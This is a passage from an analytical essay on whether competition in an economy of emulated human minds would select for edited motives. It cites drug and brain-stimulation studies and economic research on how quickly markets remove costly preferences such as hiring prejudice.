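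Many patients also say that antidepressants dull their feelings in general. In a 2017 survey by Guy Goodwin and his colleagues, 46% of 669 depressed patients on antidepressants reported emotional blunting. The survey had no placebo group, and depression itself can cause blunting, so the drugs' contribution is uncertain. But the result fits Langley's finding that the drug acted on rewards in general. An employer who tried to remove only a worker's romantic feelings might also reduce the worker's pleasure in doing a job well.

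The change can go well beyond mood. In a trial with 240 depressed patients, Tony Tang and his colleagues compared people on the antidepressant paroxetine with people on a placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Employers would probably like these changes, though self-ratings are weak evidence of how people behave.

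A single dose of a drug can change people's moral preferences within hours. In 2015 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues published an experiment in which healthy adults could give up money to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. On a placebo, people would pay about 44p per shock to spare the stranger and 35p to spare themselves. A single dose of the antidepressant citalopram raised these amounts to 73p and 60p. People who took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, would pay about 35p in either case, so they gave the stranger's pain no extra weight.

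This experiment comes about as close as any to a crude edit of a value. It changed how much people cared about harm without an obvious loss of ability, and levodopa reduced their concern for strangers without making them readier to accept shocks themselves. It is unknown whether either effect would last or extend beyond small shocks and small sums. A market could push in either direction, since a firm that makes medical decisions might pay for the extra caution and a debt collection agency might prefer workers with less of it.

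### Changed motives that a short test would miss

Some drugs create strong new desires in people who otherwise still think clearly. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine in the brain. Some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Jean-Christophe Corvol and his colleagues followed 306 patients who had no such disorder at the start. Within five years, 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one, compared with 12% of the rest. About half of the disorders disappeared within a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

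These figures come from people whose dopamine systems were already diseased, and doctors had not assigned the drugs at random. Even so, the difference is very large. The problem took years to appear, and many patients never had it. A firm that tested a similar edit for a subjective week would have approved it, and one that tested it on Carla for five years might still be wrong about Ben. A careful employer could run that longer test in less than two calendar days, but would have to repeat it for each template.

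Other patients on these drugs become fascinated by a repetitive activity, such as sorting buttons or taking a radio apart, and may continue for hours. Doctors call this punding. It is the closest medical parallel to Bostrom's worker who cares only about his task, and it shows that a crude change to the brain can produce that kind of absorption. But the drug doesn't determine which activity absorbs the patient, and the activity is seldom one that anyone would pay for.

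Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people use emotion in decisions, can change moral judgement while leaving intelligence intact. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues asked six patients with damage there about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find and kill a whole group. The patients were more willing to accept such acts than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The change was quite specific, since the patients gave ordinary answers to less emotional dilemmas and knew the usual moral rules, but six patients is a very small sample.

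The damage has much less specific effects at work. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who lost much of this region when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored far above average on intelligence tests and could discuss moral problems sensibly. Yet he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a venture that his friends had warned him against, and could spend hours deciding where to eat dinner. His case is good evidence for Hanson's defence of old mental habits in *Alexander on Age of Em*, because feelings that seemed to have little to do with accounting had been helping him do his job.

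EVR would probably have passed an hour-long accounting test, so a firm that used only such tests might have copied him a million times. A firm that gave each copy one well-defined task and then ended the copy might even have been satisfied. Hanson's defence of ordinary human habits is therefore strongest for workers who must plan their own time over months or years, and much weaker for the short-lived copies that he expects to do most of the work.

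Some people seem to improve after brain damage, according to those around them. In 2020 Marcie King and her colleagues published a study of 97 patients whose relatives or friends had rated their character after a stroke, an operation or a similar event. The raters saw an improvement in at least one of five areas, such as irritability or distress, in 22 patients (23%). That is far more than the 0.6% chance of improvement that Fisher's model gives for a large random change with 100 traits. But the comparison is loose, because a patient who became calmer could count as improved and still be unable to hold a job.

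### Electrodes and the control of reward

Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes that surgeons place in the brain and connect to a battery under the skin. Its effects are more local than a drug's, so it offers some evidence for Alexander's idea that developers could avoid side effects by confining an edit to one small region.

Deep brain stimulation leaves thinking mostly intact. Karsten Witt and his colleagues randomly assigned 123 people with Parkinson's disease to stimulation or to drugs alone. After six months, the stimulated patients did not have worse cognition overall, though they had lost some ability to produce words quickly. In another trial, with 251 patients, stimulation let doctors cut the dose of Parkinson's drugs by 39% over two years, and the compulsive behaviour that the drugs cause became less common. So two treatments for the same fault can differ greatly in how much they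 change a person's motives.

Effects on personality are harder to establish. In a 2015 study of 27 patients, Catharine Lewis and her colleagues found that six patients thought stimulation had changed their personality, while ten of the 23 caregivers surveyed thought it had changed the patient's. Patients usually reduce their medication after surgery, and the disease continues to progress, so it is hard to tell what caused these changes. A 2018 review by the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and his colleagues argued that the ethical literature on the subject had relied too heavily on a few cases.

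A Dutch man who received brain stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder became devoted some months later to the songs of Johnny Cash, whom he had never cared for. His doctors had not been trying to change his taste in music. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. A single case proves little, but the link with the battery makes coincidence less likely. An edit to an emulation's motives could presumably have the same kind of harmless side effect, which a firm would have no reason to remove.

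In 1986 doctors described a woman whose electrode, implanted to treat chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. An emulated worker who stimulated her own reward system like this would soon fail to earn her hardware costs, so selection would quickly remove her.

Alexander worries more about a boss who controls the switch. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and his colleagues steered five rats by remote control, using touches on the whiskers as cues and stimulation of a reward pathway as reinforcement. The rats climbed, jumped and crossed brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid, up to 500 metres from the operator. An outsider had replaced the animals' own priorities with a task, but the operator could see at every moment whether a rat had turned left. Nobody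 has shown that the same method could produce a good legal opinion, whose quality the boss may not recognize until years later.

### Edits that last an hour

Crude treatments can weaken sexual desire, change how much weight people give to a stranger's pain and create compulsions the person did not have before, often with little effect on test scores. In general they strengthen or weaken a motive that humans already have. No known drug makes an atheist devout or replaces a love of one subject with a love of another. Applying a thousand crude edits to a thousand templates would therefore probably add more variety in how strongly minds want things than in what they want.

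Alexander's prediction about sex looks right, at least about what is feasible, and firms would not need many rounds of selection to act on it. Creating the workers he describes, who can think of nothing but their task, would require an edit much more selective than any existing stimulant. The evidence doesn't rule out such an edit, since a developer could search through thousands of edits that no doctor would be allowed to try. Hanson's reply is strongest for long, open-ended work.

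Much of the conflict between them disappears if edits are temporary. A firm could keep one original on holiday, unedited, and send her copies to work. It could give each copy, at the start, whatever mix of stimulants and dulled desires suited the task, and the edit would end with the copy. Most minds running at any moment might then resemble Alexander's workers, although the original they were copied from had not changed. Permanent changes in her clan's values would come mainly from the choice of originals, since a woman who hated the thought of sending out such copies would get less work than one who didn't mind.

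## Market data on how quickly competition removes costly preferences

An emulated lawyer loses work if she refuses to send out drugged copies of herself. Human employers also lose money by acting on some preferences. For example, a firm that won't hire women leaves good workers to its rivals. Economists have studied how long such firms stay in business, and their figures are among the few measurements of how fast a market removes a costly preference.

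### Efficiency without intention

The idea that markets select firms much as nature selects animals goes back at least to Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed course.

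A firm has to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, so a preference they all share doesn't put it at a disadvantage. For example, if every surgeon among the templates insisted on a long lunch, none of them would lose patients over it.

Alchian compares imitation in markets to heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a pricing rule, often without knowing whether it helped. He also warns that a firm may survive for a long time through luck alone. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped once its players' wins were equal again, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years.

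In 1953 Milton Friedman used an argument similar to Alchian's to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits, since firms that fall far short should eventually fail. Friedman's conclusion goes further than Alchian's, because competition selects only among firms that someone has tried, and the best of these may be far from the best possible firm.

### What the theorems say about investors

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that among equally patient investors who choose how much to save in a competitive market, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade insurance against every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run.

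The simplest case has two investors, A and B, for whom an extra dollar is worth half as much whenever their spending doubles. After t years,

A's spending ÷ B's spending = starting ratio × (β_A/β_B)^t × (P_A/P_B)

Here β is the weight an investor gives to next year relative to this year, and P is the probability the investor gave in advance to the events that happened. If A's β is 0.96, B's is 0.95 and their beliefs are the same, the ratio grows by about 1% a year and doubles in 66 years. In a second example, A and B are equally patient, and a fair coin decides each year which of two crops succeeds. If A knows the odds but B thinks one crop has a 60% chance, the ratio grows by about 2% a year on average and doubles in 34 years.

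The formula does not include what the investors plan to buy. Someone saving for a concert hall keeps up with someone saving for a battleship, as long as they are equally patient and predict equally well. This supports the argument that values can survive if their holders wait to act on them, at least when those holders own capital.

Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in these models, but the models assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. An emulation economy that doubled every month would break that assumption. For most investors, an extra dollar might lose half its value when their spending doubles, while for a minority it might lose three quarters. The minority would benefit less from being much richer later, so they would spend more now. If the majority's spending doubled each month, the minority's would grow by only about 41%, and after 24 months the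 minority's share of spending would have fallen by a factor of about 4,000. Very fast growth would therefore select strongly for people who still value extra money when they are already rich.

Blume and Easley also show that their result can fail when markets are incomplete, and that people's preferences can then matter for survival. For example, an emulation who can't insure against becoming obsolete may save heavily because she exaggerates the danger, and end up richer than a colleague who judged it correctly. Few workers can sell shares in their future wages or insure against every new edit, so the theorems describe investors better than workers.

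### How much inefficiency survives

Firms that make the same product differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that competition between human firms does not remove waste quickly. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that within a narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India the average ratio is over five.

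Productivity gaps between American factories in the same industry did not close between 1987 and 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*. In the average industry in 2021, a factory at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th. Part of that difference comes from better machinery. After allowing for all measured inputs, the ratio was about 1.7, compared with 1.6 in 1987. It varied by industry, from 1.8 in beverages to 1.3 in vehicle bodies and trailers, for example.

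Some of this apparent inefficiency comes from how economists measure productivity. They usually measure output by sales, so a factory that can charge high prices looks productive. A factory with unusually skilled staff also looks productive if economists count only hours worked. But Syverson notes that the gaps are even wider when researchers count physical goods instead of sales, because efficient producers tend to charge less.

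A factory's productivity lead also fades. By Syverson's figures, a factory that is 30% above its industry's average this year will typically be 18–24% above it next year and 2–10% above it after five years. Measurement errors make leads seem to fade faster than they do. Like Johannsen's well-nourished beans, some of the best factories in any year are average ones that had good luck. Selection among firms therefore achieves less than the size of the productivity gaps suggests, because many winners lose the advantage that made them win, whereas a clan of exact copies would keep its advantage.

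More productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that economists have examined, but the link between productivity and growth is weaker. In 2015 Giovanni Dosi and his colleagues studied manufacturing firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and found that differences in relative productivity explained only a small part of the differences in how fast firms grew. In a model of competing clans, by contrast, the better clan takes over because it grows faster.

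An owner whose factory is nearly twice as productive as a rival's could let a personal taste raise his costs by several per cent without any danger from that rival. The less productive owner may not be able to do the same, even though his factory is still open. He may be surviving on low wages, cheap land or loyal local customers, and have no money to spare.

### Prejudice as an expensive taste

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that competition should eventually eliminate prejudiced employers. Suppose men earn $22 an hour and equally good women earn $20. An employer who insists on hiring only men pays 10% more for the same work, and a rival without the prejudice can undercut him. Becker thought such an employer could last indefinitely if he had little competition, because he could pay for the prejudice out of his profits (Black 1999, *Investigating the link between competition and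 discrimination*).

Prejudice is a useful test of the general argument because it costs employers money and some of them hold it for its own sake. Other employers may wrongly believe that women do worse work, and they could change their minds when they saw the results, without any market selection.

The deregulation of American banks provided a way to test Becker's prediction. Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely statewide. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, so *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) could compare changes in bank workers' pay between states that had deregulated and states that hadn't. It also compared bank workers with other workers in the same state, to remove the effects of anything that changed everyone's pay.

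After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, so women's pay rose by about 10% relative to men's. The share of women in managerial jobs rose by about four percentage points. Black and Strahan conclude that protected banks had been sharing profits with their staff, mostly with the men.

A fall in demand for bank workers could also have reduced pay, but the share of each state's workers employed in banking didn't fall significantly. Changes in measurable skills didn't explain the drop in pay either. It is more difficult to rule out that men had bargained harder for a share of the profits. In that case, competition removed a costly pay practice that didn't come from any manager's preference for men.

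Black also describes research with Elizabeth Brainerd on foreign competition in manufacturing between 1977 and 1994. They expected imports to do little to reduce discrimination in industries that were already competitive, but more in concentrated industries, where the four largest firms had at least 40% of sales. For each ten-percentage-point rise in imports' market share, the part of the pay gap that education and age couldn't explain narrowed by about 6.6% more in concentrated industries than in competitive ones. Rising imports in concentrated industries could account for roughly a quarter of the total narrowing in manufacturing. Differences in the decline of trade unions didn't explain the result.

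Yet imports lowered women's pay relative to men's overall, probably in part because they competed with low-skilled American workers, many of them women. Competition can therefore make a prejudice more expensive and still hurt its targets in other ways. Someone who looked only at women's average pay would have wrongly concluded that the market was rewarding prejudice.

Neither study counted prejudiced employers who went out of business. A banker who disliked promoting women as much as ever could have started promoting them because competition had made refusing too expensive. The studies measure how far competition changes what employers do, but provide little evidence about whether it replaces the employers themselves.

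### Closures among Austrian start-ups

In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2009) counted closures among 29,935 Austrian firms that started between 1978 and 2003 and had at least five workers at some point in their first year. They excluded construction, tourism and public administration. They compared each firm's share of women near the end of its first year with the industry average, and treated a low share as a sign of prejudice.

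The quarter of firms with the lowest shares of women closed at a rate about 20% higher than firms with a median share. Firms with unusually high shares lasted no longer than those with a median share. Weber and Zulehner estimate that the firms with the lowest shares lost about 18 months from a median life of 6.25 years. However, if closure rates were constant over time, a 20% higher rate would shorten that life by only about a year.

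A small firm can end up with few women by chance. An employer who ignores sex when hiring five people from an evenly mixed pool will hire five men about 3% of the time. Such accidents are rarer in larger firms, so if prejudice matters, the link between employing few women and closing should be stronger there. The link was stronger in firms with at least ten workers.

Better technology might help firms survive and also lead them to hire more women, for instance by reducing heavy manual work. To test this, the researchers looked at firms that probably had few women because few women were taking jobs in their region and industry at the time. Those firms also seemed to close sooner, though the estimates were imprecise. This fits Becker's argument that the cost of hiring men harms a firm, whatever the owner's motives.

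Part-time work is another possible explanation, because women who work short hours may provide cheap and flexible labour. The data didn't include hours, but the result held, somewhat more weakly, in industries with little part-time work. Women might also avoid firms that look likely to fail, though applicants would find that hard to judge in a brand-new firm.

The most serious rival explanation is bad management. A manager who turns away good workers because they are women may also misjudge prices, suppliers and customers, and those mistakes, rather than the prejudice, could close the firm. Prejudice would then decline because of its linkage to bad management, and the closure rate would overstate how much the cost of prejudice itself contributes to closures.

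Prejudiced firms that survived also tended to hire more women over their first five years. Weber and Zulehner interpret this as learning, but some of the increase would happen without learning, since a firm that began with few women by chance would tend to move towards the average. The published version, *Competition and gender prejudice* (2014), adds that prejudiced firms disappear faster in more competitive industries.

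### A selection advantage per year

About 26% of the Austrian firms closed during the study, which followed each firm for 8.7 years on average, so about 3% closed each year. A closure rate one fifth higher for prejudiced firms adds 0.6 percentage points, so their number falls by about 0.6% a year relative to the others. Using the median firm life of 6.25 years instead gives a closure rate of about 11% a year and a relative decline of about 2.2% a year. These figures are probably too high, because the median includes firms that were still open when the records ended.

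At these rates, the ratio of prejudiced to unprejudiced firms would take somewhere between 30 and 115 years to halve.

We can also estimate how much the prejudice cost. Women were about 46% of the staff in the average firm. If the shares roughly follow a normal distribution, they were about 14% in the lowest quarter of firms. Weber and Zulehner report a 12% pay gap between similar men and women in Austria. If the men were no more productive, the firms with few women paid about 4% more for the same work. Each 1% added to the wage bill then reduced the number of these firms relative to others by only about 0.15–0.55% a year. The earlier example of the tea-drinking clan assumed that a 1% cost lowers its odds by 1% per round, so one round in that example corresponds to about two to seven years in this market.

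Even this slow decline wouldn't reach zero, because new founders keep bringing in the same prejudices. If a quarter of new firms are prejudiced and those firms close 20% faster than the rest, their share of existing firms will eventually settle at just under 22%. In Weber and Zulehner's model, prejudice also persists as long as people with the same range of tastes keep starting firms.

Human firms and emulated clans differ most in where newcomers come from. New Austrian firms come from the general population, whereas new emulations are mostly copies of minds that have already done well. Without new scans or renewed use of archived ones, nothing would replace the clans that lost out.

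### How fast it would happen among emulations

It isn't obvious how to convert the Austrian rates to the timescale of an emulation economy. A year of human competition might correspond to a calendar year, to the time the economy takes to grow by the same amount, or to a year of the workers' experience. The table shows how much of a costly preference's original odds would remain after two calendar years if the economy doubled monthly and emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, without accounting for new founders.

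| What a year of human competition corresponds to | Equivalent human years | Left at 0.6% a year | Left at 2.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 2 | 99% | 96% |
| The same amount of economic growth | 360 | 12% | 0.04% |
| A year of workers' experience | 2,000 | 0.0006% | practically nothing |

The first row would be right if human courts, human owners or the construction of new hardware determine how fast firms fail. The last row is more realistic if the customers, managers and lenders are all emulations. All three rows assume a preference that adds about 4% to the wage bill. A cheaper preference would last longer.

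Several features of an emulation economy would make selection stronger than in Austria, including the ability to copy workers. Today, a factory owner can imitate what he sees the foreman at a more productive rival do, but he can't buy a copy of the foreman who makes that plant productive. If every firm could license the best foreman, some of the large productivity gaps between firms would disappear, along with the protection they give to owners with expensive tastes. Differences in software, reputation and organization would remain.

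Emulations would also let employers learn much sooner what their preferences cost. Suppose a prejudice costs a firm 2% of its sales, and its yearly profits vary by 10% of sales for other reasons. The owner would need about 200 years of accounts to have a good chance of noticing the loss, but could find out within seconds by testing thousands of emulated copies.

Margins would also be thinner. The banks could favour men because regulation gave them profits to share, but an employer of emulations with a 1% margin would have to draw on his own savings to pay for a preference that cost 4%. Rivals could also appear faster, since a new firm could load a trained workforce the day it found a lender. Entry depends on credit, though. The Cato Institute's *Bank Competition and Entrepreneurial Gaps* reports that bank deregulation closed about 40% of the gap between women's and men's chances of becoming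 entrepreneurs. Better banking services could explain this even if no lender became less prejudiced.

### What could keep expensive preferences alive

Regulation can protect a costly preference by keeping competitors out, as it did in American banking for decades. It can also impose the preference on everyone. Austria barred women from night shifts and did not loosen the rule until 2002, so an unprejudiced factory owner there couldn't gain by hiring them for those shifts. But such a rule gives no protection against rivals in other countries, as Bostrom pointed out about national taxes and bans.

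Clan loyalty might last for a different reason. Becker's argument applies to an employer whose taste raises his costs, but people who prefer their own kind can often work together at no cost. If Carlas like working with Carlas, a firm can run one office of Carlas and another of Bens. Competition would break up these offices only if mixed teams did better work. It would be even less likely to remove customers' loyalties. If a Carla will pay extra for a Carla as her doctor, a clinic profits by discriminating and loses her business if it refuses.

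Market power would protect the tastes of the leading clans. If training a new surgical clan is expensive, a challenger will enter only if it expects to earn back that cost, so the clan that does all the surgery can take longer lunches than its lead in skill alone would allow. This protection lasts only as long as the barrier to entry does. The American banks cut men's pay after states let competitors in, and a surgical clan could likewise give up its long lunches as soon as a challenger appeared.
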